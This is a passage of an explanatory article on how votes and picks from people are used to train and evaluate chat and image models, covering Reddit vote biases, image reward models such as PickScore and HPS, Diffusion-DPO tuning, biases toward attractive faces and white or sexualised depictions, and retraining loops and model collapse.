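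The two replies in a pair had to appear within an hour of each other, and their scores had to differ by a minimum amount. A reply with more downvotes than upvotes could serve only as the worse example. The researchers built 133 million pairs from 2011 and 2012 Reddit data, some of them for a separate task of telling real replies from random or machine-written ones.

Gao and colleagues measured three kinds of feedback on a reply: its net votes, the number of direct responses, and the length of the longest conversation that followed. Votes were only loosely related to the other two. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put the replies in the same order and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.35 between votes and direct responses and 0.33 between votes and conversation length. The correlation between direct responses and conversation length was 0.86. Gao and colleagues suggest that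 people who upvote a comment may feel they have said enough.

DialogRPT ranks replies differently when it predicts upvotes than when it predicts conversation length. For the message "I love NLP!", it gave the highest vote score (0.61) to a reply offering a free textbook and a much lower one (0.35) to "Can you tell me how it works?" For conversation length, it ranked the question first. Training on upvotes will therefore produce a different model from training on conversation length, even with data from the same threads.

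On new pairs of replies, DialogRPT picked the one with more votes 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Choosing by length alone was right 53% of the time, and choosing by the individual words in the reply was right 57% of the time. The text of a comment therefore carries information about its score, but a model of this size (about 355 million parameters) still chose wrongly in about a third of pairs.

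The researchers also tested whether feedback from Reddit helps to rank machine-written replies. Five people judged each of 1,000 pairs of replies from DialoGPT, an earlier chat model. A weighted mix of the three feedback predictions matched their judgments 63% of the time, compared with 54% to 55% for methods based on how probable the reply was. Agreement rose to 79% when the researchers added a classifier that checked whether a reply looked human. They did not report how well that classifier did alone, so it is unclear how much the votes contributed to the 79%. The experiment tested the selection of replies and did not train DialoGPT.

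The judges' preferences matched predicted votes better than predicted replies. In the best-fitting mix, votes had a weight of 1.0, conversation length 0.48, and the number of direct responses −0.50. Other things being equal, the judges liked a reply less if it was the kind that draws many direct responses.

### What the timing rules leave out

The one-hour limit reduces the advantage of an early comment but doesn't remove it, because an hour is a long time in a busy thread. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset, a collection of about 385,000 comparisons between Reddit answers, has a stricter rule. It includes a pair only if the higher-scoring answer is no older than the other. Suppose an answer from 9:00 has 40 points and one from 9:30 has 90. The later answer had less time to collect votes, so a head start cannot explain its lead. If the 9:00 answer had the higher score, the dataset would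 leave the pair out, because the extra half hour might explain the difference.

Comparing answers to the same post also holds the subreddit and topic constant. But the 9:30 answer may have arrived just as the post reached Reddit's front page, and its author may be well known there. It may also have had lucky early votes, which affect how many people see a comment on Reddit. By default, the site shows only the top 200 comments under a post, even when there are thousands.

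In 2021, researchers at Anthropic first trained reward models on votes from Reddit and Stack Exchange, then trained them on comparisons they had asked people to make. They found that the first round reduced the number of these comparisons they needed. This is a sensible use of a noisy signal because the second round can correct some of the errors from the first.

### What one planted vote does

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, tested whether early votes influence later ones by assigning the first vote at random. Without random assignment, high-scoring comments may attract more upvotes because they are better. For five months, the researchers gave each new comment on a news site an upvote, a downvote or nothing. The site's name is secret, but MIT News describes it as similar to Reddit and puts the number of comments at 101,281. Readers viewed the comments more than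 10 million times and rated them some 308,000 times, according to Live Science's *Why Positive Online Ratings Hold Surprising Sway*. That is about three ratings per comment, so a single planted vote was a large part of the score an early reader saw.

The planted upvote made positive ratings 32% more likely and raised final scores by 25% on average. A planted downvote had no lasting effect on average, because some readers followed it while others upvoted the comment to correct it, and the two reactions cancelled out. Taylor (2013), summarising the experiment in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, adds that the planted votes encouraged more people to vote. The researchers found little sign that the planted votes attracted voters who were already more favourable, and concluded that at least part of the effect came from people changing their opinion.

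Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, ran a similar experiment on Reddit itself, with 93,019 posts and 96,486 comments. They added their votes after a random delay of up to an hour, recorded the scores four days later and subtracted their own vote. The results differ from those of the earlier experiment:

| Planted vote | Comments on the unnamed site | Reddit posts | Reddit comments |
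|---|---|---|---|
| Upvote | +25% | +11% | no clear effect on the average |
| Downvote | no net effect | −5% | −37% |

One likely reason is how the sites order posts and comments. The unnamed site ranked comments by time, so a downvoted comment stayed where readers could see it and correct its score. Reddit ranks by score, so a comment that loses a point early may move down the page before anyone upvotes it. Glenski and Weninger did not test this explanation. Their averages are less exact than they look, because a tiny fraction of posts and comments receive most of the votes. The direction of the effects is more reliable. With the top 1% of scores removed, upvoted posts still ended with significantly higher scores, and downvoted posts and comments with significantly lower ones.

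Both experiments studied votes rather than models, but their results matter to anyone building comparisons from scores. If luck typically moves a score by 10% to 40%, then two comments with 50 and 55 points are close to a tie, whereas a comment with twice the points of its neighbour probably did appeal to more people. This is a good reason to require a minimum score gap, as DialogRPT does. However, a minimum gap doesn't protect against the occasional post that gets a very high score partly through early luck. One early upvote made a Reddit post about 25% more likely to reach 2,000 points, and a post with that score will beat nearly everything it is compared with.

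People may not notice how other people's votes influence their own. In a survey that Glenski and Weninger cite, Reddit users reported that this effect was small.

### What communities reward

Even without luck or timing, a score would reflect the taste of the people who voted. *The Language of Approval* (Goyal, Lambert and Chandrasekharan, 2026) studied which kinds of writing earned high scores in 100 subreddits between May and September 2020. It compared posts in the top quarter of their subreddit's scores for the month with posts in the bottom half from the same day, and adjusted for the poster's record, such as earlier scores and account age.

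Posts that opened a broad discussion did better than narrow requests for help. A shift of one standard deviation toward broad discussion multiplied the odds of a high score by 1.43. The sample had three ordinary posts for every high-scoring one, so this would raise the chance of a high score from 25% to about 32%. Readable writing had a similar effect (1.40), while posts made up largely of questions did worse (0.71). Toxic language reduced the odds by 5%, and a new account by 6%.

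These are causal effects only if no other factor affects both how people write and the votes they receive. That is a strong assumption, since clear writers may also have more interesting things to say. Even as correlations, the figures suggest that a model trained on votes for posts would learn to favor other qualities besides accuracy and helpfulness. For instance, a plain request for help would tend to count as a bad example, even though such requests may be the reason a support forum exists.

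Models that have not been trained on a community's votes are poor at guessing them. Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *VASTU*, tested this on 75,000 comments from 15 subreddits, half of them from the top 5% of their community's scores and half from the bottom 70%. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen high-scoring comment above a randomly chosen low-scoring one, with 0.5 as chance:

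| Model | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Choosing the less toxic comment | 0.45 |
| GPT-5-mini, best prompt | 0.57 |
| DialogRPT | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o, told the community and shown the parent comment | 0.62 |
| Gemma 3 4B, fine-tuned on votes | 0.65 |
| The same, told the community and shown the parent comment | 0.71 |
| ModernBERT, trained on all communities together | 0.73 |
| ModernBERT, trained on each community separately | 0.74 |

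With a simple prompt, the large models missed more than 80% of the comments that communities had rated highly. The researchers read 150 of GPT-4o's mistakes and found that it often rejected short jokes, swearing and references that only regulars would understand. In subreddits with expert standards, such as one for historians, it sometimes approved comments that merely sounded authoritative.

The 80% figure probably overstates the problem. The simple prompt asked whether a comment was in the top 5% of its community, and half of the test comments were, so a model that took the question literally would say yes too rarely. The prompted models also answered only yes or no, while ModernBERT gave a probability, which makes a high AUROC easier to reach. Gemma is a fairer comparison because it also gave only a label, and it beat GPT-4o despite being far smaller. So training on votes does teach a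 model something that prompting does not bring out.

It is less clear what models learn from upvotes. Goyal and colleagues argue that each community needs its own model, but separate training improved ModernBERT by only 0.01, compared with a variation of 0.04 between communities. The labels, from 2016 and 2017, don't control for when comments were posted, so some comments marked as unpopular may simply have been posted late. No model could identify those from the text, and we don't know what the best possible score would be. The test also measures only whether models can recognise popular comments. A model that fails it might still write comments that a community likes, and the researchers did not use any of their models to train a chatbot.

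### Votes and the answers Reddit generates

Votes can also be connected with a model's output even if the model was not trained on them. Reddit's search assistant, Reddit Answers, retrieves posts and comments and combines them into one written answer. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) asked it 10,000 questions three times each and compared the comments it used with those it did not use in the same threads.

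The comments used in answers were mostly ones the community had already voted to the top. Their median score was higher than that of 91% of the comments in the thread, compared with 45% for the rest. They had appeared a median of 1.2 hours after the post, compared with 5.9 hours, and 92% of them replied directly to the post, compared with 53% of all comments. Comments with a score of zero or less made up 5.1% of the total but only 0.5% of those used. If an early vote lifts a comment on Reddit, it may therefore also improve the comment's chance of appearing in an answer.

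This is evidence about a deployed system's output, but it is observational. A comment that answers the question well tends to attract votes and is also a good choice for the assistant, so the pattern could arise even if the software ignored scores. The main result held up when the researchers checked for such hidden factors. But to settle whether the scores themselves have an effect, someone would have to change them while leaving the comments alone, as the experiments with planted votes did.

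Votes also can't fully explain which posts the assistant retrieves. When a question was repeated about five hours later, the assistant retrieved exactly the same posts only 42% of the time for larger communities and 25% for smaller ones, even though the scores of older posts would hardly have changed.

The assistant and the voters mostly agreed on style, both favouring formal comments over personal stories and cheerful comments. They differed on toxic comments, which scored slightly higher than others in the same thread, but which the assistant was slightly less likely to use than other comments of similar prominence. In the study of 100 subreddits, by contrast, toxic posts scored slightly lower. Because that study covered posts rather than comments, and both effects are small, neither result supports a general rule about whether Reddit rewards hostility.

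The assistant then removed most of the personal voice that remained. Words like "I" and "my" made up 3.3% of the quoted comments but 0.06% of the answers. Voters can't be responsible for this last step, because GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 also used far fewer such words than the comments did when they answered the same questions, and only 18 of their 4,932 web citations were to Reddit.

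## What do users' choices among images teach an image generator?

A comment's score on a forum depends partly on who saw it and when. Picks avoid most of that problem, because the user sees all the candidates together and they all come from the same prompt. Often the person choosing also wrote the prompt and knows what they wanted. But a pick only shows which of the available pictures the user preferred. Someone who dislikes all four pictures in a Midjourney grid may still enlarge the least bad one, and the record looks the same as if they had loved it.

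JourneyDB holds about four million Midjourney pictures that users chose to enlarge, but it leaves out the ones they rejected, so developers can't build comparisons from it. Midjourney does not publish how it trains its models, and researchers who wanted comparisons have had to collect their own.

### Who picked, and on what instructions

For *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) built a website that generated two pictures for each prompt a user typed. The user clicked one of them or declared a tie. The site then replaced the loser with a new picture, and this continued until the user changed the prompt. The researchers had also tried showing four pictures, or two without the option of a tie, but users engaged less and agreed with one another less. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) note in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* that the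 only instruction was "Click the image you personally prefer".

Users came from social media and had to sign in. The researchers banned people who made choices unreasonably fast or generated sexual content, though some such content remained. In all, 6,394 users made 968,965 choices on 66,798 prompts. These choices contain less information than the same number of independent comparisons would, because the winning picture stays on the screen for the next round. A picture that survives five rounds therefore appears in five of the comparisons.

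The data for ImageReward, another reward model from 2023, came from crowdworkers who judged pictures made from other people's prompts. They described and rated the pictures, then ranked them by "image-text alignment, high fidelity, and harmlessness". This produced 136,892 comparisons from 8,878 prompts.

The HPS (Human Preference Score) series drew on both users and annotators. For the first version, researchers collected about 25,000 choices, covering some 100,000 pictures, from users of a Discord chat server run by Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. For the second, annotators ranked pictures from several generators, four at a time. They were instructed to judge the pictures on a mix of personal aesthetic appeal, image quality and match to the prompt.

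### From picks to PickScore

Kirstain and colleagues used their picks to train a reward model, PickScore. They started from CLIP, a model that had learned from captioned images to turn a text and a picture into two lists of numbers (vectors) that are similar when the text describes the picture. PickScore multiplies the two vectors together:

score = T × (prompt vector · picture vector),

where T is a scaling number that the model learns. Training adjusts the vectors until the scores, put through the Bradley–Terry formula, fit the recorded picks. For a tie, the target is 50% for each picture, which pulls the two scores together. Comparisons from heavily used prompts count for less, so that one user with a favourite prompt can't dominate. The training took less than an hour on eight graphics processors.

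The researchers tested PickScore on 500 choices from prompts it had not seen. A correct prediction earned one point, and a prediction earned half a point if either it or the user's answer, but not both, was a tie:

| Who or what predicted the pick | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 56.8 |
| LAION-Aesthetics predictor | 56.8 |
| CLIP, before training on picks | 60.8 |
| ImageReward | 61.1 |
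| HPS, first version | 66.7 |
| Human experts | 68.0 |
| PickScore | 70.5 |

Kirstain and colleagues call this performance superhuman, but the experts were the researchers' friends and colleagues, who had to guess what another person wanted from that person's prompt. With 500 choices, sampling error is also about two points, so the lead over the experts is small. The gain over CLIP is much larger and shows that the model learned something from the picks. PickScore had an advantage in the comparison with ImageReward and HPS because it had trained on picks from the same website.

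Even so, a score of 70.5 is not far above guessing. Some of the remaining errors must occur because users' tastes differ or because the same user would choose differently on another day, and the test can't separate these errors from ones caused by faults in the model.

### What people pick

The picks also showed that people's taste in generated images differs from what researchers had been measuring. The usual test of a generator, the Fréchet Inception Distance, measures how closely its pictures, as a group, resemble real photographs. Kirstain and colleagues asked people to rank the output of three generators, each at three settings of guidance, which controls how strongly the prompt steers the picture. Of these nine combinations, the ones people preferred tended to do worse on the Fréchet Inception Distance (a correlation of −0.90 between win rates) and better on PickScore (0.92).

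The researchers suspect that strong guidance explains the reversal, because it makes pictures more vivid, which people tend to prefer, but less similar to ordinary photographs. Nine combinations are too few to estimate the number precisely. Still, a developer who trains on picks should expect vivid images rather than realistic ones. When PickScore and CLIP ranked pictures differently, PickScore often gave the higher score to the more attractive one, sometimes even though it matched the prompt less well.

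### Filtering with the LAION-Aesthetics predictor

The LAION-Aesthetics predictor, which did no better than guessing in this test, has probably affected more generated images than any other scorer of its generation. LAION compiled the web images used to train Stable Diffusion. Its predictor is a simple formula applied to CLIP's output and fitted to people's ratings of how good individual pictures looked. It ignores the prompt. The developers of the first Stable Diffusion models used it to restrict the later stages of training to images with a predicted rating above 5 out of 10.

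The predictor may still have worked as a filter despite its failure on Pick-a-Pic. Two pictures from one prompt often look about equally polished, whereas web images range from paintings to blurred product photos, and a crude predictor may separate those well enough. But filtering a whole training collection passes on the raters' tastes to every user of the model. Mannering and colleagues cite a 2026 audit by Jordan Taylor and others, which found that the predictor gives images of women systematically higher scores than images of men and of LGBTQ+ people. Keeping only high-scoring images would therefore change who appears in the training data, as well as how good the pictures look.

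### Choosing the best of a hundred pictures

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n selection. For each of 100 prompts, Kirstain and colleagues generated 100 pictures, using five random starting points and 20 versions of the prompt, some of them padded with phrases such as "award-winning". They then asked people to compare PickScore's top picture with another one:

| PickScore's top picture compared with | People preferred PickScore's |
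|---|---|
| A random picture from the plain prompt | 71.4% |
| A random picture from all versions of the prompt | 82.0% |
| CLIP's top picture | 71.3% |
| The LAION-Aesthetics predictor's top picture | 85.1% |

This is good evidence that users' picks can improve the pictures a generator delivers, because people judged the results. The padded prompts seem to have made the average picture worse, since a random picture from the full set was easier to beat than one from the plain prompt. The aesthetics predictor's choices were even easier to beat, perhaps because it ignores the prompt and can give a high score to a beautiful picture of the wrong thing.

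### Tuning the generator on picks

Generating a hundred pictures to select one takes a lot of computation. Developers can instead tune the generator. The most direct way is to train it to imitate the pictures users picked, but this works only if those pictures are better than what it already produces. *Diffusion-RPO* (2024) reports that imitating the winning pictures in the Pick-a-Pic dataset greatly improved Stable Diffusion 1.5 but made the newer SDXL worse. Many of those pictures came from models that were better than Stable Diffusion 1.5 but worse than SDXL.

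Comparisons are more useful in this situation, because even two mediocre pictures can show which features people like. Diffusion-DPO, published by Wallace and colleagues in 2024, adapts direct preference optimization to image generators. The original method needs the probability of each output, which is impractical to compute for a diffusion model, a generator that starts from random noise and removes it step by step. Diffusion-DPO uses the model's skill at removing noise as a substitute. The program adds known noise to a picture, has both the new and the old version of the model estimate that noise, and compares their errors:

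gain = old model's error − new model's error

loss = −ln σ( k × [gain(picked) − gain(rejected)] ),

where k is a positive number that combines the penalty weight β with the number of denoising steps. The loss falls as the new model gets better at reconstructing the picked picture relative to the rejected one.

*Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (2025) compares imitation with Diffusion-DPO on SDXL. In PickScore's usual units, imitation raised the average score from 22.03 to 22.24, and Diffusion-DPO raised it to 22.56. By PickScore's formula, Diffusion-DPO's gain of 0.53 means people would pick the tuned model's picture over the original model's about 63% of the time. Diffusion-DPO did not change the LAION-Aesthetics rating. Imitation helped slightly here but was harmful in the 2024 results, so its effect on a strong generator seems to depend on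 details of the training.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two gains, so it can improve while the model's pictures get worse. If the new model becomes slightly worse at the picked picture (a gain of −0.1) and much worse at the rejected one (−0.5), the loss improves exactly as much as if the gains had been 0.4 and 0. *Diffusion-SDPO* (2025) shows this happening in Diffusion-DPO, where images became oversaturated or distorted as training continued, and proposes a safeguard.

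### Who judges the tuned model?

Most recent work on tuning image generators uses reward models to evaluate the result, and sometimes the same reward models are also used to select the training data. In *Towards General Preference Alignment*, Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026) had SDXL generate eight pictures for each prompt and ranked them by their average position under five scorers: PickScore, HPS, ImageReward, CLIP and the aesthetics predictor. They treated the best picture as picked and the worst as rejected, then evaluated the tuned model with the same five scorers. The model tuned with Diffusion-DPO's loss beat the original SDXL on 82% of prompts according to PickScore and on 85% according to ImageReward. The researchers' own method did slightly better on average.

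These win rates are much higher than the 63% estimated above, but they are weak evidence of what users prefer. The experiment shows that tuning can raise the scores it is designed to raise. The win rate on CLIP, which mainly measures how well a picture matches its prompt, was only 56%, so the tuning seems to have improved the pictures' appearance more than their accuracy.

Hu and colleagues also question the Bradley–Terry model. A user might pick A over B for its colours, B over C for its composition, and C over A because it fits the prompt better. No set of scores can represent these circular preferences, because A would need to score higher than itself. Their method is meant to handle such preferences, but the experiment couldn't test this because average ranks put the eight pictures in a single order.

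Lee, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *FestDPO*, provide better evidence, because they trained on people's picks and also asked people to judge the results. They worked with fast generators, which turn noise into a picture in one or a few steps and don't allow even Diffusion-DPO's indirect estimate of probability. FestDPO therefore generates a dozen pictures with the new model and a dozen with the old one, and measures how closely each group clusters around the picked and the rejected picture. If the new model's outputs lie closer to the picked one, its estimated probability has risen. On 80 prompts, people gave these average ratings:

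| Model | Match to the prompt | Appearance |
|---|---|---|
| SDXL-Turbo, untuned | 3.68 | 3.15 |
| Tuned with DrPO | 3.70 | 3.16 |
| Tuned with PSO | 3.77 | 3.29 |
| Tuned with FestDPO | 4.20 | 3.86 |

The three tuned models learned from the same collection of picks, but two of them barely improved, so the training method can matter more than having the picks. The gain from FestDPO is large, although 80 prompts is a small sample and the researchers were testing their own method.

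### Attractive faces

If people pick a picture for reasons other than its quality, a reward model will learn those reasons too. Mannering and colleagues tested one such reason, the attractiveness of faces. Their 47 participants each ranked the faces in 20 sets of four. Half the faces were photographs of celebrities, but participants believed that a model had generated all of them. Some had to rank the images "in terms of image fidelity/quality" and the others in terms of "your aesthetic preference". Afterwards, participants rated each face's attractiveness from 0 to 100.

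The main test used only the two photographs in each set, since neither could have a generator's flaws. Participants tended to rank the face they found more attractive higher, whether the wording asked about quality (p = 0.0018) or aesthetics (p = 0.0006), where p is the probability of a pattern at least this strong if attractiveness made no difference. The tendency was stronger under the aesthetic wording, though the evidence for this difference is weaker (p = 0.028). An effect probably exists, but these p-values don't measure its size. The results may also exaggerate it, because people who had just ranked a face first might rate it as more attractive to be consistent.

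To see whether this could affect a leaderboard, the researchers replayed the participants' choices in 10,000 simulated tournaments using Elo ratings, a chess system that turns wins and losses into points. When the less attractive photographs from each set competed against the more attractive generated faces, the generated faces finished about 124 points ahead, which corresponds to winning about 67% of comparisons. When the more attractive photographs competed against the less attractive generated faces, the photographs led by only 12 points.

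The two contests were unequal, so their results alone don't show that generated faces had an advantage whatever their looks. The gap in average attractiveness was 34 points in the first contest (67.9 against 34.1) and only 10 in the second (63.5 against 53.7), because participants found the generated faces more attractive overall. If the Elo lead grows in a straight line with the gap, generated faces would lead by about 19 Elo points at equal attractiveness, and looks would account for the other 105 in the first contest. Two results aren't enough to confirm that the relationship is a straight line. The researchers also made the simulated contests lopsided on purpose, so the simulation shows that a leaderboard could be skewed in this way, but not that any existing one is.

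### Attractiveness in the reward models

Mannering and colleagues next checked whether reward models had learned the same preference. They took 100 celebrity photographs and used an editing model to strengthen or weaken 40 features one at a time, including "attractive", "young" and "wearing hat". They then measured how closely each model's score followed the strength of the edit:

| Scorer | Correlation with "attractive" |
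|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 |
| PickScore | 0.64 |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 |
| MPS | 0.49 |
| ImageReward | 0.30 |

For the first four models, no feature had a stronger correlation than "Attractive". It was not among the five strongest features for plain CLIP or the aesthetics predictor, neither of which had trained on comparisons between images. Since several of the reward models started out as CLIP, the preference for attractive faces probably came from the picks. ImageReward's lower figure fits the study's finding on wording, because its raters had instructions about fidelity rather than personal taste. But ImageReward also differs from the others in its prompts, raters and design, so the instructions may not explain the lower figure.

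The editing model may have changed more than attractiveness, for example by smoothing out blemishes in the image itself. Real photographs avoid this problem, and in two collections of them, HPSv3's scores still correlated moderately (0.35) with people's ratings of attractiveness, which accounted for about 12% of the variation in scores.

The effect grows when a developer optimises for the score. The researchers used ReNO, which leaves the generator unchanged and repeatedly adjusts its random starting noise to raise the picture's score. They used the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face" and optimised for HPSv2.1. Another model rated the attractiveness of the faces from 0 to 1, and the average for the generator PixArt-α rose from 0.15 to 0.87. The optimised pictures no longer matched the prompt, even though HPSv2.1 is supposed to reward pictures that do.

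Mannering and colleagues also tried to correct the scores after the fact. They estimated each face's attractiveness, then adjusted the scores as little as possible to make them nearly independent of it. For pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5, this reduced the correlation between HPSv3's score and attractiveness from 0.33 to 0.09. The correction takes little computation, but it relies on a model that has learned a particular group's idea of attractiveness. A lower correlation also doesn't show that the corrected scores recognise good pictures better, or that a generator tuned on them would produce more varied faces. Asking raters about quality instead of taste would address the problem earlier, but in the study this reduced the effect without eliminating it.

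### Sexualised images and perceived race

Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (*Bias at the End of the Score*, 2026) used ReNO to look for other side effects. They optimised the input noise of three fast, openly available generators but did not test commercial systems, which may use other reward models and add their own safety filters. ReNO also pushes each picture much harder towards a high score than ordinary use would, so it shows what a reward model favours better than it predicts what users will see.

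The first experiment used harmless prompts, such as one for a woman holding a phone. Optimising for PickScore raised the share of pictures that a classifier flagged as sexual by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. The share of visible skin also increased 2.3 times as much for women as for men. PickScore had the largest effect of the reward models tested. Its training data may explain this, since Pick-a-Pic's users typed whatever they liked and the filters missed some sexual material. Abdel Magid and colleagues note that an earlier audit had found child sexual abuse material in the dataset. They did not retrain PickScore on cleaned data, which would test this explanation.

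The second experiment asked whether optimisation changes who is in the picture. The researchers searched for noise from which a generator would produce, for example, an Asian woman when the prompt said only "a photo of a doctor". They then optimised the picture and compared it with portraits of people who had stated their own race and gender. Among pictures first classified as showing someone who was not White, these shares were classified as White afterwards:

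| Optimised for | Reclassified as White |
|---|---|
| HPS | 89.2% |
| ImageReward | 76.1% |
| CLIP | 36.2% |

Pictures that were first classified as White almost always stayed so. Part of the change in the other pictures may have occurred because the starting noise was unusual and any disturbance could push the generator back to its usual output, but this can't explain why HPS had so much more effect than CLIP from the same starting points. When the researchers lowered the scores instead of raising them, the pictures mostly kept their original classification. The percentages are rough because the classification also relied on CLIP and may share its errors.

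Such biases can also come from sources other than users' picks. Optimising for CLIP, which was not trained on picks, still changed the perceived race in over a third of cases. VQAScore, which measures how well a picture matches its text, ranked White people above Black people for positive descriptions and below them for negative ones, whereas HPS and ImageReward ranked White people highest even for descriptions such as "dishonest".

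ImageReward did best on attractive faces and badly on race, so careful instructions to raters don't remove every bias. The direction of gender bias can also vary. In this study, optimising pictures for ImageReward turned 39% of women into men, according to the classifier. When Mannering and colleagues optimised 300 face portraits for HPSv2.1, 61 changed from male to female and only 3 the other way. A developer correcting for one tendency would therefore need to test each reward model on each sort of picture.

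### Would a reward model for each user help?

Developers could respond to these problems by giving each user a personal reward model instead of looking for a single standard. Someone who prefers plain faces or muted colours would then no longer get the majority's choice. Midjourney has offered something similar since 2024. Users choose between pairs of pictures to build a profile, and can then have the generator adapt to it.

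Bai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Personalize at Test Time*, tested the idea on 631 Pick-a-Pic users. Fitting a whole reward model to one person would take far more picks than anyone makes. They therefore trained a shared model that scores every picture on 50 visual dimensions, which they had condensed from 512 attributes such as art style, mood and composition. A user's reward for a picture is a weighted sum:

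reward = w₁ × (score on dimension 1) + … + w₅₀ × (score on dimension 50).

Only the 50 weights differ between users, and the program chooses them so that the Bradley–Terry formula fits that user's past picks. Each weight is the average across all users plus a personal adjustment. The method penalises large adjustments, so the weights for a user with few picks stay close to the average.

Personal weights correctly predicted 77.1% of 50 further choices per user, compared with 69.5% for weights shared by everyone. This suggests that many of a general reward model's errors reflect real differences in taste. The 77.1% figure may be somewhat too high, because Pick-a-Pic kept each winning picture on the screen. Unless the researchers held out whole prompts, the same picture could appear in both the training and the test choices.

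The evidence that users would like the results is weaker. Bai and colleagues adjusted the starting noise of Stable Diffusion 3.5 to raise each user's personal reward, and the new pictures won 63.0% of comparisons with the ordinary ones. But the users never saw the pictures. A language model, GPT-5.5, judged them after inferring each user's taste from ten of their past choices. Scores from PickScore, HPS, CLIP and the aesthetics predictor showed no consistent difference in general quality, which at least suggests that the personal rewards were not just making every picture more polished.

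Personal weights also leave some of the biases in place. The researchers trained all 50 dimensions to give higher scores to pictures that people had picked, so many of them could contain a preference for attractive faces, which a user can't remove by changing the weights. The pull towards the average affects new users most. A user whose picks favour sexualised or stereotyped images would get more of them, a risk that Bai and colleagues acknowledge. Personal reward models could serve differing tastes in style, but they are a poor remedy for harm to the people depicted rather than to the person choosing.

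## What happens when models are retrained on the outputs people picked?

Users post many of the pictures they pick, and developers gather training data from the web, so the next version of a generator may learn from outputs that people chose from the last one. In a retraining loop, developers repeatedly train a model on outputs of its earlier versions. Researchers first studied loops in which nobody picked the outputs, and they worried that each model would be worse than the one before, a decline they called model collapse.

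### Model collapse

One cause of collapse is sampling error. Suppose one in 1,000 of a model's pictures shows a rare bird, and a developer trains the next model on 1,000 of these pictures and nothing else. There is a 37% chance that none of them shows the bird. If so, the next model cannot learn about it, and neither can the models that follow.

*Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) describes a mathematical version of model collapse that Shumailov and others studied in 2023. A program fits a bell curve to some data, draws a new sample from the curve, and fits another curve to that sample. As this repeats over many rounds, the spread shrinks towards zero and the average drifts away from the true average.

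Experiments with actual models have given milder results. Shumailov's team repeatedly fine-tuned a small language model on its own text. Its error in predicting real text rose at first, then levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. Later models also wrote text that the original would never have produced.

Whether this counts as collapse depends on the definition, and Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one experiment with a face generator, the Fréchet Inception Distance between generated and real pictures doubled within five rounds and then stopped rising. The team that ran the experiment called this collapse because the model had got worse, but another team disagreed because the distance had stopped rising.

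Keeping real data in the training set limits the damage. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, proved this for linear models, which are much simpler than image generators. If each round replaces the old data with new outputs, the error grows without limit. If each round adds the outputs to the old data, the error stays below a fixed bound. When the data set gets bigger every round but contains only outputs, the error still grows without limit, though more slowly, so the larger amount of data doesn't explain the difference.

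Ferbach and colleagues have a related result for more general models. If a model can fit the real data closely enough and starts near its best fit, retraining it on a mixture of real data and unfiltered outputs brings it back to that best fit. An earlier proof covered only mixtures in which outputs made up less than a third of the data.

### Adding a choice

Sampling error removes outputs at random, whereas people's picks favour some outputs over others. Ferbach and colleagues model this as a loop with three steps:

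1. The model generates K outputs independently.
2. A user picks one of them, with probability proportional to exp(r), where r is the output's reward.
3. The developer trains the next model on the picks, and the loop starts again.

If the next model learns to reproduce the picks exactly, then for any output x,

new probability of x = old probability of x × K × (average chance that x wins against K − 1 random outputs).

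An output that wins more often than one time in K therefore becomes more common. With a very large K, the random competitors closely represent the model's whole range, and the formula becomes

new probability of x = old probability of x × exp(r(x)) / (average of exp(r) over all outputs).

For example, suppose a model produces pictures of types A and B equally often, and users are twice as likely to pick A as B from a mixed pair. We can then set exp(r) to 2 for A and 1 for B. With K = 2, a quarter of the pairs contain only A, a quarter contain only B, and half are mixed. The share of A among the picks is 1/4 + 1/2 × 2/3, or 58.3%. With K = 4 it is 62.7%, and it approaches 66.7% as K grows.

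One round has a modest effect, but the effect compounds:

| Rounds of retraining | Share of A, K = 2 | Share of A, very large K |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.3% | 66.7% |
| 2 | 66.4% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 73.9% | 88.9% |
| 5 | 85.6% | 97.0% |
| 10 | 97.7% | 99.9% |

Users like B as much in the tenth round as in the first and would still pick it in a third of mixed pairs, but by then they rarely see a mixed pair.

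With very large K, each round doubles the odds of A, so after t rounds the odds are 2^t. One such round matches preference tuning with a penalty weight of β = 1, and t rounds match β = 1/t, because the factor exp(r/β) in the tuning formula is then exp(r) raised to the power t. Ten rounds of retraining on picks therefore have the same effect as tuning once with β = 0.1.

### Why the reward rises and its variance vanishes

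Ferbach and colleagues prove that each round raises the average of exp(r) by at least

(K − 1)/K × (variance of exp(r)) / (largest value of exp(r)).

In the example with K = 2, the average starts at 1.5, the variance is 0.25 and the largest value is 2. The average is therefore guaranteed to rise by at least 0.0625 in the first round, and it actually rises by 0.083.

The variance appears in the formula because picking can only change the model if outputs differ in reward. If they all have the same reward, each is equally likely to be picked and the model doesn't change. If they differ, the better ones are picked more often than they are generated, and the average reward goes up. But the average can't exceed the highest reward, so the gains over all rounds must add up to a finite total. This is possible only if the variance shrinks to zero, which means that nearly all outputs eventually have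 the highest reward.

If several outputs share the highest reward, however, the theory predicts that the model will keep producing all of them in their original proportions. For instance, if type A includes red and blue pictures that users like equally, and the first model makes three red ones for every blue one, the last model will too. In practice, the blue ones could still disappear by chance, as the rare bird did. The loop also cannot find pictures better than the best ones the first model could already produce.

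### What real data guarantees

Now suppose that half of the training data in every round is real and contains A and B equally, while the other half consists of picks with very large K. If a is the share of A in the current model, its share in the next one is

1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 2a/(1 + a).

From 50%, this rises to 58.3% after one round and 61.8% after two, then settles at 64.0%. The final share depends on how much of the data is real:

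| Real data in each round | Final share of A |
|---|---|
| 90% | 52% |
| 50% | 64% |
| 10% | 91% |
| None | 100% |

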